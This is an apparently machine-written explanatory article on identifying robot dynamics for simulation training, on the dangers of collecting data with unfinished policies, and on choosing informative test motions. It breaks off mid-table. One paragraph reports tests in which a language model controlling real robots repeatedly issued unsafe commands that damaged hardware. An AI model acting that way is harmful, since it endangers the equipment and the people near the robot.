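# Collecting data safely to identify a robot's dynamics, without exploring with an unfinished policy

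## Identifying a robot's dynamics, and the loop that uses unfinished policies

System identification means estimating the parameters of a model of a physical system from the system's recorded inputs and responses. In robotics, the model is often a physics simulator, and the parameters are quantities that determine how the robot responds to a command, such as the mass and inertia of each link, friction and damping in the joints, the gain of the motors, and the delay before a command takes effect. Some of these values are on a data sheet. Engineers estimate the others by moving the real robot, recording the commands and the resulting motion, and adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the recording.

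Many robot controllers are now developed in simulation, and they depend on these estimates. Reinforcement learning improves a policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into commands) by trial and error, but it takes so many trials that running them on hardware is impractical. Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. If the simulator's friction is wrong, the policy learns to control a robot that behaves slightly differently from the real one.

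Identifying a robot's dynamics requires data from the real machine. A scripted motion, a human operator, or a controller that already works can drive the robot during recording. Another option, popular in research, is to run the policy that is still in development, refit the simulator to the recorded data, retrain the policy, and run it again. This loop produces data about the task the robot has to perform, but it also puts a policy on the hardware before anyone has good reason to trust it.

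### The simulator, the robot and the gap between them

Let ξ be the list of the simulator's dynamics parameters. The simulator uses ξ to compute the robot's next state from a command and the current state, such as joint angles and velocities, so a different ξ gives a different next state. Engineers can't look up the ξ of a real robot, but they have state transitions, which are recorded steps that each consist of a state, the command applied and the state that followed. A rollout, one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the trial, typically yields hundreds of transitions.

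The reality gap is the difference between how the simulator and the robot respond to the same commands. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) attribute it to physical phenomena the simulator omits, inaccurate parameter values, and errors from computing motion in discrete time steps. Identification can correct only the parameter values. At best, a policy trained in a simulator with this gap performs somewhat worse on the robot than it did in simulation, but Muratore and colleagues consider outright failure more likely. If the simulator has too little friction, the policy's commands can be too weak to get the robot moving. Wrong parameters can also make the motion unstable, which endangers people and the robot.

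*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) includes a very simple example of the estimation problem. A known force F pushes a point mass along a line, and its mass m and damping c are unknown. The motion obeys F = mẍ + cẋ, where ẋ is velocity and ẍ is acceleration, so a recording of force and motion leaves only m and c to solve for. Real robots have more unknowns. For the humanoid in *ASAP* (2025), there were 50: a shift of the base's centre of mass in three directions, a correction to the base's mass, and corrections to two gains in each of 23 joints, one that sets how hard the motor pulls toward the commanded position and one that damps the motion.

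Identification can return a single value of ξ or a distribution over values. The single value is the one that fits the data best, typically in the sense of the smallest mean squared error between recorded and simulated motion. A distribution, written p_φ(ξ), says how probable each candidate ξ is; φ (phi) stands for the numbers that fix its shape, such as the mean and variance of each parameter. The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, and engineers can train on it directly. In domain randomization, the simulator draws a fresh ξ from p_φ at the start of each simulated rollout, and the training looks for policy weights θ (theta) that do well on average:

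maximize over θ:  E_{ξ∼p_φ} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward of a policy with weights θ in the simulator with parameters ξ, and E is the average over the draws. In its initial training, *ASAP* drew friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.1 and control delays between 20 and 40 milliseconds, and pushed the simulated robot every ten seconds.

*FADA* (2026) describes domain randomization as standard in humanoid control. The difficulty is choosing φ. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to open a cabinet drawer while the cabinet's sideways position varied. The arm learned the task when the standard deviation was 2 cm. When they increased it toward 10 cm, the arm still reached the handle but no longer opened the drawer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even a range wide enough to contain the true value is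 of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

Real data can show where to place the distribution. Offline fitting does this once, using data already collected. Online adaptation refits the distribution repeatedly, each time using new rollouts of a policy produced in the previous round.

### Intermediate policies

An intermediate policy is one that runs on hardware before the process that produces it is finished. Training may have stopped early, so that the policy performs poorly even in its own simulator, or it may have run to the end in a simulator that is still inaccurate. In the second case the policy looks finished, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal the problem.

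In most published loops, each round fully trains a policy in a simulator that is still provisional, then runs it on the robot. Completing the training does not ensure that the policy will work there. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) worked with a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a free-swinging pole at its end. The policy has to swing the pole up and balance it. Policies trained only on the parameter values from data sheets and design drawings solved the task excellently in simulation and failed completely on the device. The researchers' later estimates of the mean masses and lengths each differed from these values by less than 10%. They believe that these small errors together changed the dynamics enough to explain the failure.

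Cutting training short is less common, though there is no sharp line between shortened and full training. In their simulated drawer experiments, Chebotar and colleagues started each new round from the previous round's weights, which cut the reinforcement learning from 200 iterations to 10. *BayRnTune* (Huang, Sontakke and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on reusing weights in this way. A policy from such a round has trained only briefly on its current simulator, after much more training on earlier, less accurate ones.

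In their review of adaptive methods, Muratore and colleagues call running intermediate policies on the physical device "the most likely point of failure". This is their judgement about the literature, not a measured failure rate, but they have built such a loop themselves.

### SimOpt, the model case

SimOpt, published by Chebotar and colleagues in 2018, is the version of this loop that later work most often takes as its reference. Their paper lists earlier versions, including one that alternated between optimizing a two-legged robot's motions in simulation and recalibrating the simulator from how they ran on the robot. SimOpt's contribution was to adapt a whole distribution of simulators, with only partial observations of the real scene, and to show the result on two real arms. One iteration runs as follows.

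1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning in simulators drawn from the current distribution p_φ(ξ). The distribution is a Gaussian, so φ consists of a mean vector and a covariance matrix.
2. Run the policy on the real robot a few times and record the observations, τ_real.
3. Draw many values of ξ from p_φ, run the same policy in each of those simulators, and record the simulated observations, τ_ξ.
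4. Score each ξ by how far τ_ξ lies from τ_real, and move the distribution toward the values with low scores.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new distribution.

Step 4 solves this problem, where φ is the old setting of the distribution and φ′ the new one:

minimize over φ′:  E_{ξ∼p_φ′} [ E_{π_φ} [ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ] ]  subject to  D_KL(p_φ′ ‖ p_φ) ≤ ε

Here π_φ is the policy trained on the old distribution, and it produces both sets of observations. The discrepancy D adds up the absolute and squared differences between simulated and real observations over the whole rollout, with a separate weight for each observed quantity. The outer average is over simulators drawn from the new distribution, and the inner average is over runs of the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The constant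 ε caps this divergence in a single step.

The cap is needed because π_φ was trained only on simulators from the old distribution. If φ′ moves far away, π_φ may behave senselessly in the new simulators, and comparing its simulated runs with the real ones would then give little information about ξ. The formula is a compromise, since ideally one would judge each candidate φ′ by training a policy for it and running that policy on the robot. Chebotar and colleagues rejected this because it would take far too many robot trials.

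There was far more simulated experience than real experience. Each of the 64 graphics processors in a cluster ran 150 simulated robots, which gave 9,600 simulated rollouts for every update of the distribution. The real robot supplied three rollouts per iteration, and the researchers reused them for several updates in a row.

In the first task, an ABB Yumi arm held a peg on a soft rope and had to swing it into a hole set at 45 degrees. Each iteration began with about seven minutes of training. The first policy missed the hole. After one iteration the peg came much closer but did not go in, because it has to enter at a slight angle, which is hard to do with a rope. After two iterations the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the second task, a Franka Panda arm had to open a cabinet drawer, with about 22 minutes of training per iteration. The first policy reached the handle and began to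 pull, but it did not keep the gripper at a right angle to the drawer. One finger pushed too hard on the handle from below, which forced the gripper open. After one iteration the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

Six exploratory rollouts were enough for the peg and three for the drawer, which is very little robot time. The early failures also did little harm, since the peg on its rope missed the hole and the gripper gave way. A balance error in a walking robot would do more harm.

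A simulator fitted in this way can match the robot's behaviour on the task even if individual entries of ξ are wrong. In the drawer task, the mean friction of the handle rose from 0.001 to 2.13 in the simulator's units, and in the peg task, the rope's bending damping rose from 0.01 to 0.49. Rope density hardly changed from its initial 2,500. The first guess may have been right, or density may have had no detectable effect on the recordings. The covariance matrix from the peg task also showed joint compliance and joint damping varying together, since too much of one can make up for an error in the other.

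Chebotar and colleagues show that the loop can work. Their four research questions covered ordinary domain randomization, very wide distributions, the number of robot trials and the range of tasks, but not whether the data had to come from the policy in training. Their results therefore don't show whether rollouts from a safer source would have corrected the simulator equally well.

### Bayesian domain randomization

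Bayesian domain randomization, or BayRn, the method of Muratore and colleagues' paper of 2020, has the same outer shape but drops the comparison of trajectories. It looks for the distribution whose policy earns the most on the real robot:

maximize over φ:  J_real(θ(φ)),  where θ(φ) maximizes E_{ξ∼p_φ} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

J_real is the total reward measured on the robot, and θ(φ) denotes the weights produced by training on p_φ. The objective does not measure how closely the simulator resembles the robot. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value and how uncertain that prediction is, learns from past rounds how φ relates to real reward. Bayesian optimization then uses it to pick the next φ, either because the predicted reward is high or because little is known about that φ. The method needs only one number per rollout, so the researchers could apply it to a ball-in-a-cup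 task where they recorded no observations for SimOpt to compare. The drawback is that the Gaussian process needs about 5 to 10 results before its predictions are meaningful, so the procedure starts by training policies on randomly chosen distributions and running all of them on the robot.

On the pendulum, the median policy passed the success threshold under BayRn, SimOpt and a fixed random distribution, though the fixed distribution gave much more variable results. SimOpt solved the task in most cases. In others, Muratore and colleagues observed what they call a downward spiral, in which the fit settled on extreme parameter values, the next policy was useless, and its rollouts were such poor data that the next fit was even worse. They attribute this to a circular dependency, since the identification needs sensible rollouts and the policy needs a sensible simulator. BayRn avoids this dependency,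 but it uses only the real reward, so it cannot distinguish a training run that failed in simulation from one that succeeded there but did not transfer.

### Why people use the loop

The main argument for online adaptation is that running the policy collects data from the states it visits. These are a small part of the states a robot could reach, and errors in the simulator matter mostly there. *HumanoidNDM* (2026), a method for humanoids that imitate recorded motions, measures how well the data cover the area around these states. It divides the neighbourhood of each state and command on the current policy's path into small cells, counts how many contain data, and adjusts the exploration accordingly.

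The simulator therefore need not be right everywhere. Chebotar and colleagues needed one in which the policy's swing ended where the real one did, and they did not try to measure the rope's diameter or stiffness. Their discrepancy D weighted the peg's position twenty times as heavily as a joint angle. They also found an advantage in running the policy in simulation instead of replaying the recorded commands. A policy reacts to what it observes, so its joint movements reflect quantities that the fit does not include. When they left the cabinet's sideways position out of the comparison in simulated tests, the policy's joint movements still yielded meaningful corrections.

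Another reason is performance. According to Muratore and colleagues' review, policies trained on adapted distributions usually perform better on the real robot than those trained on fixed ones, although the pendulum results suggest that on an easy task, adapting may improve consistency more than the typical outcome. Some robots also face conditions that change while they work. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) want a quadrotor to cope with wind and new payloads within seconds, and they object that one offline method needed 75 minutes of real-world data.

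In *An Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that data gathered along a policy's own path over-represent the regions it already visits and neglect the rest. This weakens the argument about relevant states, because if the policy is wrong about the task, the task may have to be done in the neglected regions.

### Loops in current research

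SimOpt's loop is still in use after eight years, although newer simulators and algorithms than the ones it used have long been available. *LoopSR* (2024) alternates between collecting data on real legged robots and continuing their training in simulation, and work from 2025 and 2026 extends this pattern to other machines.

The real-sim-real loop of Shi and colleagues is the closest descendant. A six-jointed arm pushes a block to a target. After each round, the researchers refit friction, mass and similar parameters, retrain the policy, and run it on the arm. Under the first policy, the gripper slipped along the side of the block, which went in the wrong direction and never reached the target, but by the fourth round the block reached it. The divergence between simulated and real paths fell from 16.4 to 1.0 along one axis and from 36.3 to 0.8 along the other, although along the first axis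 it rose from 1.7 to 5.0 in the third round.

The same researchers counter the bias they describe by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for gathering informative data. The term grows with the gap between simulator and robot, so the policy has the strongest incentive to leave the task and explore when the simulator predicts the robot's behavior least accurately.

Pan and colleagues removed the pause between rounds. The latest version of the policy flies their quadrotor, sending 50 commands per second. Meanwhile, other processes fit a network to the difference between predicted and measured acceleration and retrain the policy on the corrected model. The policy therefore controls the quadrotor while still in training, although its first version was fully trained on a simple model. Under large disturbances, the average hovering error was 0.105 m, compared with 0.552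 m for a conventional adaptive controller.

*HumanoidNDM* applies the loop to the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. A simulation-trained policy collects data on the robot, a neural network learns the dynamics from the data, and the network's predictions guide the fine-tuning of the policy. Then the loop repeats. The network takes the place of a simulator that has a short list of physical parameters, so there is no ξ to inspect at the end. In simulated tests with 200 recorded trajectories, the method cut position errors by 30% and rotation errors by 47% compared with using the original policy unchanged. According to the paper, most methods still put the simulation-trained policy on the robot without further adaptation.

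In the newest version, *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), the learner is a language-model agent that writes the robot's control code, rather than a neural controller. The robot runs a program once, then the agent replays it in simulation and edits the simulator until the replay shows the same behaviour. The agent then tests several repairs in simulation before choosing the code for the next physical run. With about ten minutes of robot time per task, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, which included folding towels and scanning barcodes, while the best competing method succeeded in 3. Hu and colleagues give the cost and danger of physical trial and error as a reason for the design, which confines all robot runs to one late phase that an operator can watch in a single session.

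## How an unfinished policy damages robots and endangers people

The loop first runs a policy on the robot when the simulator is least accurate, so the policy that collects the data has learned to control a robot with the wrong parameters. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) object to SimOpt and similar methods for this reason in *DROPO*. They expect policies trained in incorrect simulators to misbehave on the real setup, and they note that someone must supervise the hardware carefully while such a method runs.

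### From a wrong parameter to a violent motion

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. *The Open Ant* (2026), which introduces a robot for reinforcement learning research, reports this problem in early attempts to transfer policies out of simulation. A policy can therefore depend heavily on a simulator parameter that still needs correcting.

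A single joint is enough to show what can follow. A controller measures the joint's speed ω every dt = 0.01 s and applies a braking torque of −kω, with gain k = 10 N·m·s/rad. The torque stays constant until the next measurement. Acceleration is torque divided by inertia I, so without friction the speed one step later is

ω_next = ω − (kω/I)·dt = ω · (1 − k·dt/I)

If the simulated joint has an inertia of 0.10 kg·m², then k·dt/I equals 1, the factor in brackets is 0, and the joint stops in one step. No other gain stops it as quickly, so training that rewards quick stops would converge to this gain.

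Now suppose the real joint has an inertia of only 0.04 kg·m². The factor becomes 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. At each step, a torque that would just stop the heavier joint reverses the lighter one and leaves it moving 1.5 times as fast. A speed of 0.1 rad/s becomes −0.15, then 0.225, then −0.34. After ten steps, or a tenth of a second, the speed has grown to about 5.8 rad/s, and the controller commands 58 N·m instead of the initial 1 N·m.

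The joint becomes unstable when the factor drops below −1, which happens at any inertia under 0.05 kg·m², half the simulated value. An error in the other direction does little harm. With a true inertia of 0.20, the factor is 0.5 and the joint just takes longer to stop. Before the identification, nobody knows whether the simulated inertia is too high or too low. Domain randomization helps if its range is wide enough. Training on inertias from 0.04 to 0.10 would favour a lower gain, and with k = 4 the joint is stable over the whole range. If the range went down only to 0.08, training would not push the gain that low.

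This joint also tolerates larger model errors than many robots do. A 10% overestimate of its inertia leaves a factor of about −0.1, which no one would notice, but errors under 10% may have made Muratore and colleagues' pendulum policies fail completely.

Real motors have a maximum torque, and engineers often set a lower limit in software. With a limit of 5 N·m, the speed of the light joint can change by at most 5 × 0.01 / 0.04 = 1.25 rad/s per step. The growth ends after four steps. The joint then alternates between about 0.5 rad/s in one direction and 0.7 rad/s in the other, reversing every hundredth of a second at full torque. Its position hardly changes, but the motor heats up as if it were lifting its maximum load, and the gear teeth strike each other at each reversal. If the joint is a robot's ankle, the robot probably falls.

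Menlo's *Deep Dive*, the technical documentation for a pair of robot legs called Asimov, describes a milder case on real hardware. The motor gains in the simulator left the joints underdamped, so they overshot their targets and swung back and forth before settling, and the policy learned to control joints that behaved this way. The motor controllers on the real legs worked properly, but the robot vibrated on startup because the policy's corrections overshot and each overshoot triggered a larger correction in the next cycle. Menlo mentions no damage, but says that such a mismatch can ruin the transfer from simulation to the real robot even when every parameter value looks physically plausible.

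### Unfamiliar states, added noise and no reset

A neural policy's failures can also be much harder to predict than those of a fixed gain. If a small error takes the robot into a posture that was rare or absent in training, the network's next command is likely to be worse, which moves the robot even further from the postures in its training data. In their review, Muratore and colleagues describe deep neural networks as brittle when their inputs change, and they expect the move from simulation to reality to magnify this weakness.

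In July 2025, a humanoid called DeREK began to thrash about violently. According to Futurism's *I'm so sorry*, its handler, Cix Liv, explained that he and his colleagues had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. The explanation is his own, but it makes sense, because a policy that balances by pushing against the floor has nothing to push against in the air and may keep correcting harder. Liv asked people to share the video so that he could pay for repairs.

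Exploration noise adds to the danger. If the light joint in the example starts exactly at rest, it stays there, because −1.5 times zero is zero, but any disturbance sets off the growth. Exploration noise is such a disturbance, and researchers add it on purpose because a policy that keeps repeating one motion produces repetitive data. Muratore and colleagues describe a study that added noise to a walking robot's policy to get more varied recordings for the simulator, and comment that this "can be considered dangerous". *The Open Ant* requires that random exploration not compromise the robot's integrity when learning on hardware, which restricts either the robot's design or the algorithm.

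A fall in simulation damages no hardware and injures no one. When *ASAP* trained its humanoid policies there, it ended an attempt as soon as the robot strayed 1.5 m from the motion it was copying, and later tightened that limit to 0.3 m. The next attempt began at a random point in the motion, with the robot already in the right posture. A real attempt ends when the robot regains its balance, someone catches it, or it hits the floor. *ASAP* therefore needed a separate walking policy, trained to take over after each motion and keep the robot upright until the next one.

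*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a robot arm to catch and reset a small humanoid while it learns. The arm can't carry a full-size humanoid, so the paper suggests an industrial arm or a bridge crane for larger robots.

### What breaks on different robots

An arm bolted to a table cannot fall, so the main danger is collision. Many arms use position control, in which the motor applies more torque the further the joint is from its commanded angle. If the policy commands a point two centimetres below the table top, the arm presses on the table until the motor reaches its limit or something gives way. In SimOpt's drawer task, the gripper gave way when the handle forced it open.

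Tests described in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) did more harm. The researchers let GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, control real robots. They abandoned the official test series after the model repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable commands, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was injured. The model seemed to understand the tasks better than it could carry them out safely. It had not been trained in a faulty simulator, so the tests can't be used to estimate how often a loop like SimOpt's breaks things. They do suggest that bad commands can cause harm even when the robot can't fall over.

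For legged robots, a fall can release far more energy than a runaway joint. The Unitree G1 humanoid weighs about 32 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 160 joules, over 200 times the energy of the light joint spinning at 5.8 rad/s. An emergency stop doesn't help much, because cutting the power stops an arm from swinging out but makes a standing humanoid collapse.

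A fall can damage a robot's joints as well as its outer shell, since the ground can apply more torque to a joint than the joint's own motor can. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a separate policy that takes over once a fall is unavoidable. The training penalizes loads above each joint's mechanical capacity and external torques above the motor's maximum rating. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares falls caused by a push while standing, a push while walking, and a motor failure. Each kind of fall damages different parts of the body, so padding the parts damaged in one may leave the robot unprotected in another.

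Recent accidents show what can happen when a robot falls. In October 2026, one day after Unitree unveiled its H2-X humanoid, the robot attempted a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, fell, and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports that a robot training for a competition in China hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. Neither robot is known to have been running an unfinished policy, but a fall caused by an inaccurate simulator could do the same damage.

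Heat and wear damage a robot more slowly, and it may look stable in the meantime. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) tested a four-legged robot carrying a 3 kg load on flat ground at 1 m/s. With a policy trained without accounting for motor temperature, the front left knee motor overheated and the robot had to stop within seven minutes. With a policy trained using a reward that included a temperature term, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty.

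The robot in *The Open Ant* gradually wore holes in its feet while it learned on hardware. Such wear is a problem for identification even when the repair is cheap, because contact with the ground changes as the feet wear away. The first and last recordings then describe slightly different robots, and a fit with one constant friction value blends the two.

### People within reach

Humanoids have put people at risk during tests as well as at public shows. In May 2025, a Unitree H1 thrashed while hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory. Such frames are common because they keep the robot from tipping over, according to Heise's *Malfunction*. The frame did not restrain the arms and legs, and the engineers switched the robot off before it hit anyone. In September 2026, another Unitree humanoid began doing spinning kicks at the start of a movement test in a laboratory in Shaoxing. A foot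 passed just in front of an engineer's face, and the robot knocked his phone several metres away, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, which gives no cause.

Helping a robot that has lost its balance can be just as risky. Kenh14's *Robot hình người của Trung Quốc mất kiểm soát* reports that a G1 fell during a show in February 2026, and when a man, apparently its operator, ran to hold it, a flailing limb bloodied his nose. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning policies that get the robot back up by any means. He has no access to the robot's training, but his explanation is plausible. A reward that counts only getting up doesn't penalize the robot for flailing while someone is leaning over it.

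How badly such a blow hurts depends on the robot's strength and where the blow lands. In June 2026, a G1 kicked a child in the stomach at a demonstration in Xinjiang. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that the child was in pain but not seriously hurt, and that the robot's joints produce over 100 N·m of torque. Half a metre from the joint, a torque of 100 N·m produces a steady push of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg object, not counting the effect of the leg's speed. In a lawsuit reported by Futurism, citing CNBC, a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that one of the company's robots malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. No court has confirmed this account.

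These accidents show that a person standing next to a humanoid has almost no time to react. During data collection, someone usually stands nearby to attach cables, catch the robot or press the stop button. The accidents don't show whether unfinished policies hurt people more often than finished ones.

A person can't step back from a robot they are wearing. In *Error-Aware Policy Learning*, Kumar, Ha and Liu (2021) worked on a hip exoskeleton that helps its wearer recover from a push. They rejected the SimOpt approach as too dangerous to be practical for a machine that interacts so closely with a person. Collecting relevant data would have meant pushing a wearer off balance while an unproven policy applied torque to their hips. They trained and tested their policy on simulated people instead.

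The danger also depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues mention another group that updated an assistive walking policy with data from patients paralysed on one side, and they describe the result as robust. But they argue that recovering from a push would be much harder to practise on a patient without compromising safety. This is a judgement about risk, and they cite no case of an injured wearer.

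### Two broken humanoids

*ASAP* is the most informative published case because it reports what the researchers ran, what broke and how the damage changed their plans. They wanted a G1 to perform agile movements copied from videos of people. They first trained policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robot and recorded the motion. They used the recordings to train a delta action model, a network that adds a small correction to each command so that the simulator reproduces what the real robot did. Finally, they continued training the policies in the corrected simulator.

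The researchers chose five motions to record, partly for safety: a kick, a forward jump, a step forward and back, balancing on one foot, and a jump on one foot. They ran the policy 30 times for each motion and added ten minutes of walking. The dynamic motions quickly overheated the joint motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection.

The researchers originally planned to learn a correction for all 23 joints, but they estimated from simulation that this would need more than 400 recorded clips, which they could no longer collect. They reduced the correction to four ankle joints, partly because a linkage in the G1's ankle is especially hard to simulate, and trained it on 100 clips. They do not explain how the 100 clips relate to the 150 runs. The smaller correction still reduced the average error in body position, from 61 to 50 mm on the kick and from 159 to 112 mm on a celebration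 move that was not among the five recorded motions.

The policies that collected this data were intermediate only in that the researchers planned to retrain them in a better simulator. They had finished training in simulation and could follow the motions on the real robot, though not very well, so *ASAP* is not an example of a half-trained policy damaging a robot. The paper attributes the damage to heat from dynamic motion, and even a flawless controller would heat the motors if it made the robot jump on one foot thirty times. The inaccurate simulator may have contributed, for instance by teaching the policy to use more torque than necessary, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

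The case also does not provide enough information to calculate a failure rate. Dividing two robots by 150 runs gives 1.3%, but the paper does not report how many other attempts there were, how many robots were used, or how worn the motors were before the first one failed. It describes the two robots as "broken to some extent", which could mean anything from a burnt motor to a write-off. The case still shows that collecting data with learned policies can break expensive hardware even in a competent laboratory, and that the damage can limit how much of the robot researchers can identify.

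### How often does it go wrong?

In their review, Muratore and colleagues call intermediate policies the most likely point of failure, which is a comparison with the other steps of the loop. Training a policy or refitting a distribution happens on a computer, where a mistake wastes only time. "Failure" could also mean a rollout that harms nothing but yields useless data, as in the downward spiral they saw on their own pendulum. The ranking is convincing, but it does not imply that running intermediate policies usually goes badly. They also mention an iterative design for a walking robot whose intermediate policies were reasonably safe to run.

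The best evidence that robots can run unfinished policies without damage comes from small robot arms. SimOpt reported no damage to its two arms in nine exploratory rollouts, and no damage was reported to the arm that pushed a block in Shi and colleagues' loop. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) gathers many more runs, with 3,718 labelled runs of seven learned policies on small SO-101 arms, including failures. The runs took place at only three stations, one of them with two arms, so failed attempts are unlikely to have regularly disabled an arm. However, these policies had learned from human demonstrations rather than in a simulator, and the number of runs does not rule out repairs between them.

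A few rollouts without harm are weak evidence that a policy is safe. A robot with a 28% chance of harm in each rollout would complete nine in a row without harm about one time in twenty. Papers also tend to describe the version of an experiment that worked, so a paper that doesn't mention damage is weaker evidence than one that states nothing broke.

Someone who has to approve a data collection needs the risk of the whole series. If each rollout has a probability p of a harmful event and the rollouts are independent, the probability of at least one such event in n rollouts is

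1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for this kind of loop. If p is 5%, the chance that at least one of nine rollouts damages the robot or hurts someone is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If p is 1%, the chance over 150 rollouts, as in *ASAP*, is 78%. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require p to be under 0.6% for nine rollouts and under about 1 in 2,900 for 150.

Treating rollouts as independent is a rough assumption, because rollouts of the same policy share its flaws. Harmful events therefore tend to cluster, and an operator who stops after the first one can avoid the rest. Refitting the simulator should make later policies safer, but hot motors and worn joints raise the risk again over a long session. The formula is still more useful than judging a plan by a single rollout, whose risk may look acceptable.

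### Where "unsafe" is the right word

Calling an unfinished policy "unsafe" overstates the risk for a small, fixed arm in a closed cell, with low torque limits and a few slow rollouts. The likely result is a failed trial or a damaged gripper, and an operator can stop most failures by switching off the motors. The risk is similarly low for small robots that stay close to the ground, since they cannot fall far, but *The Open Ant* reports worn feet, so they still need inspection. A strong arm that works against rigid objects needs more caution, as does any arm whose workspace people can enter.

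The word applies to full-size humanoids and other robots that need active control to stay upright, because either a policy failure or an emergency stop can make them fall. It also applies to jumps, kicks and other motions near the limits of the motors, where *ASAP* gives reason to worry even about a fully trained policy. It applies to drones as well.

A low failure rate is not enough to justify running an unfinished policy when a person wears the robot or has to stand within its reach. A laboratory can accept the cost of repairing a broken ankle joint on a G1, but it cannot accept an injury to the engineer beside the robot, especially when a scripted motion might have supplied the data.

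## Which motions reveal the parameters

Before the robot moves, engineers can check whether a planned motion will supply the data they need. They calculate the error to expect in each parameter from the planned joint angles over time, the robot's geometry and a rough estimate of the measurement noise. This calculation also helps to explain why unfinished policies often collect poor data.

### The model in linear form

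For a robot built from rigid links, the torques at the joints are

τ = M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) + f(q̇)

Here q, q̇ and q̈ are the joint angles, speeds and accelerations. M holds the inertias, which change with the robot's posture, C covers Coriolis and centrifugal forces, g is gravity and f is friction. Written out, these terms are long, but with a suitable choice of parameters, each parameter only multiplies some function of the motion. The model therefore shortens to

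τ = Y(q, q̇, q̈)·θ

Here the vector θ stands for the dynamics parameters, as is usual in identification, rather than a policy's weights. The matrix Y, called the regressor, depends only on the motion and the geometry. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) traces work on identifying robot arms back to 1986 and describes the model's linearity in θ as the property that makes least squares suitable. According to Leboutet, Roux and colleagues (2021), in *Inertial Parameter Identification in Robotics*, this linearity requires that the links be rigid, the joints have no backlash, and any nonlinearity in the friction be negligible. They list 13 parameters per link: six for its inertia, three for mass times the position of the centre of mass, the mass itself, the motor's inertia, and two for friction.

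Each recorded sample gives one equation per joint. Stacking the samples turns Y into a tall matrix W, and least squares finds the parameters with the smallest squared torque error:

θ̂ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀτ,  with covariance σ²(WᵀW)⁻¹

The covariance formula assumes that W is exact and that the torque errors are independent, with standard deviation σ. The square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries are the standard errors of the parameters. The formula does not use the measured torques, so a planned motion is enough to compute the covariance.

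The matrix F = WᵀW/σ² is the Fisher information of the recording if the errors are Gaussian. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than F⁻¹. If F shows that a motion can't determine a parameter, engineers have to change the motion or use other knowledge.

Walking robots make and break contact with the ground, and engineers often estimate their parameters using a simulator that has no convenient linear form. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) approximate F by computing how strongly the simulator's predicted next state responds to a small change in each parameter, then adding up these sensitivities along the motion. They compute the sensitivities at their current parameter estimate because they don't know the true values, so a bad first estimate can lead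 to a poor plan. The linear model avoids this problem because W does not depend on θ.

### One joint, worked through

Take a single joint with inertia I and viscous friction b, turning about a vertical axis so that gravity plays no part:

τ = I·q̈ + b·q̇

If the joint turns at constant speed, q̈ is zero and the inertia I drops out of the equation, so even a long recording can determine b but not I. A slow sweep across the joint's range is almost as bad, since only the short periods of speeding up and slowing down provide information about I.

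Now let the joint follow q = 0.3·sin(2πt), a swing of 0.3 rad to either side once per second. Its peak speed is 0.3 × 2π = 1.88 rad/s and its peak acceleration 0.3 × (2π)² = 11.8 rad/s². Over whole periods, the square of a sine averages one half, and the products of speed and acceleration cancel. With 1,000 samples, the information about I comes from Σq̈² = 500 × 11.8², and the information about b from Σq̇² = 500 × 1.88². If the torque noise is 0.5 N·m, the standard errors are

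for I: 0.5 / √(500 × 11.8²) ≈ 0.0019 kg·m²
for b: 0.5 / √(500 × 1.88²) ≈ 0.012 N·m·s/rad

Suppose a safety rule halves the permitted peak speed. Engineers can meet it in several ways, which affect the data very differently.

| Motion | Peak speed (rad/s) | Peak acceleration (rad/s²) | Standard error of I | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 rad at 1 Hz | 1.88 | 11.8 | 0.0019 | 0.012 |
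| 0.3 rad at 0.5 Hz | 0.94 | 3.0 | 0.0076 | 0.024 |
| 0.15 rad at 1 Hz | 0.94 | 5.9 | 0.0038 | 0.024 |
| 0.075 rad at 2 Hz | 0.94 | 11.8 | 0.0019 | 0.024 |

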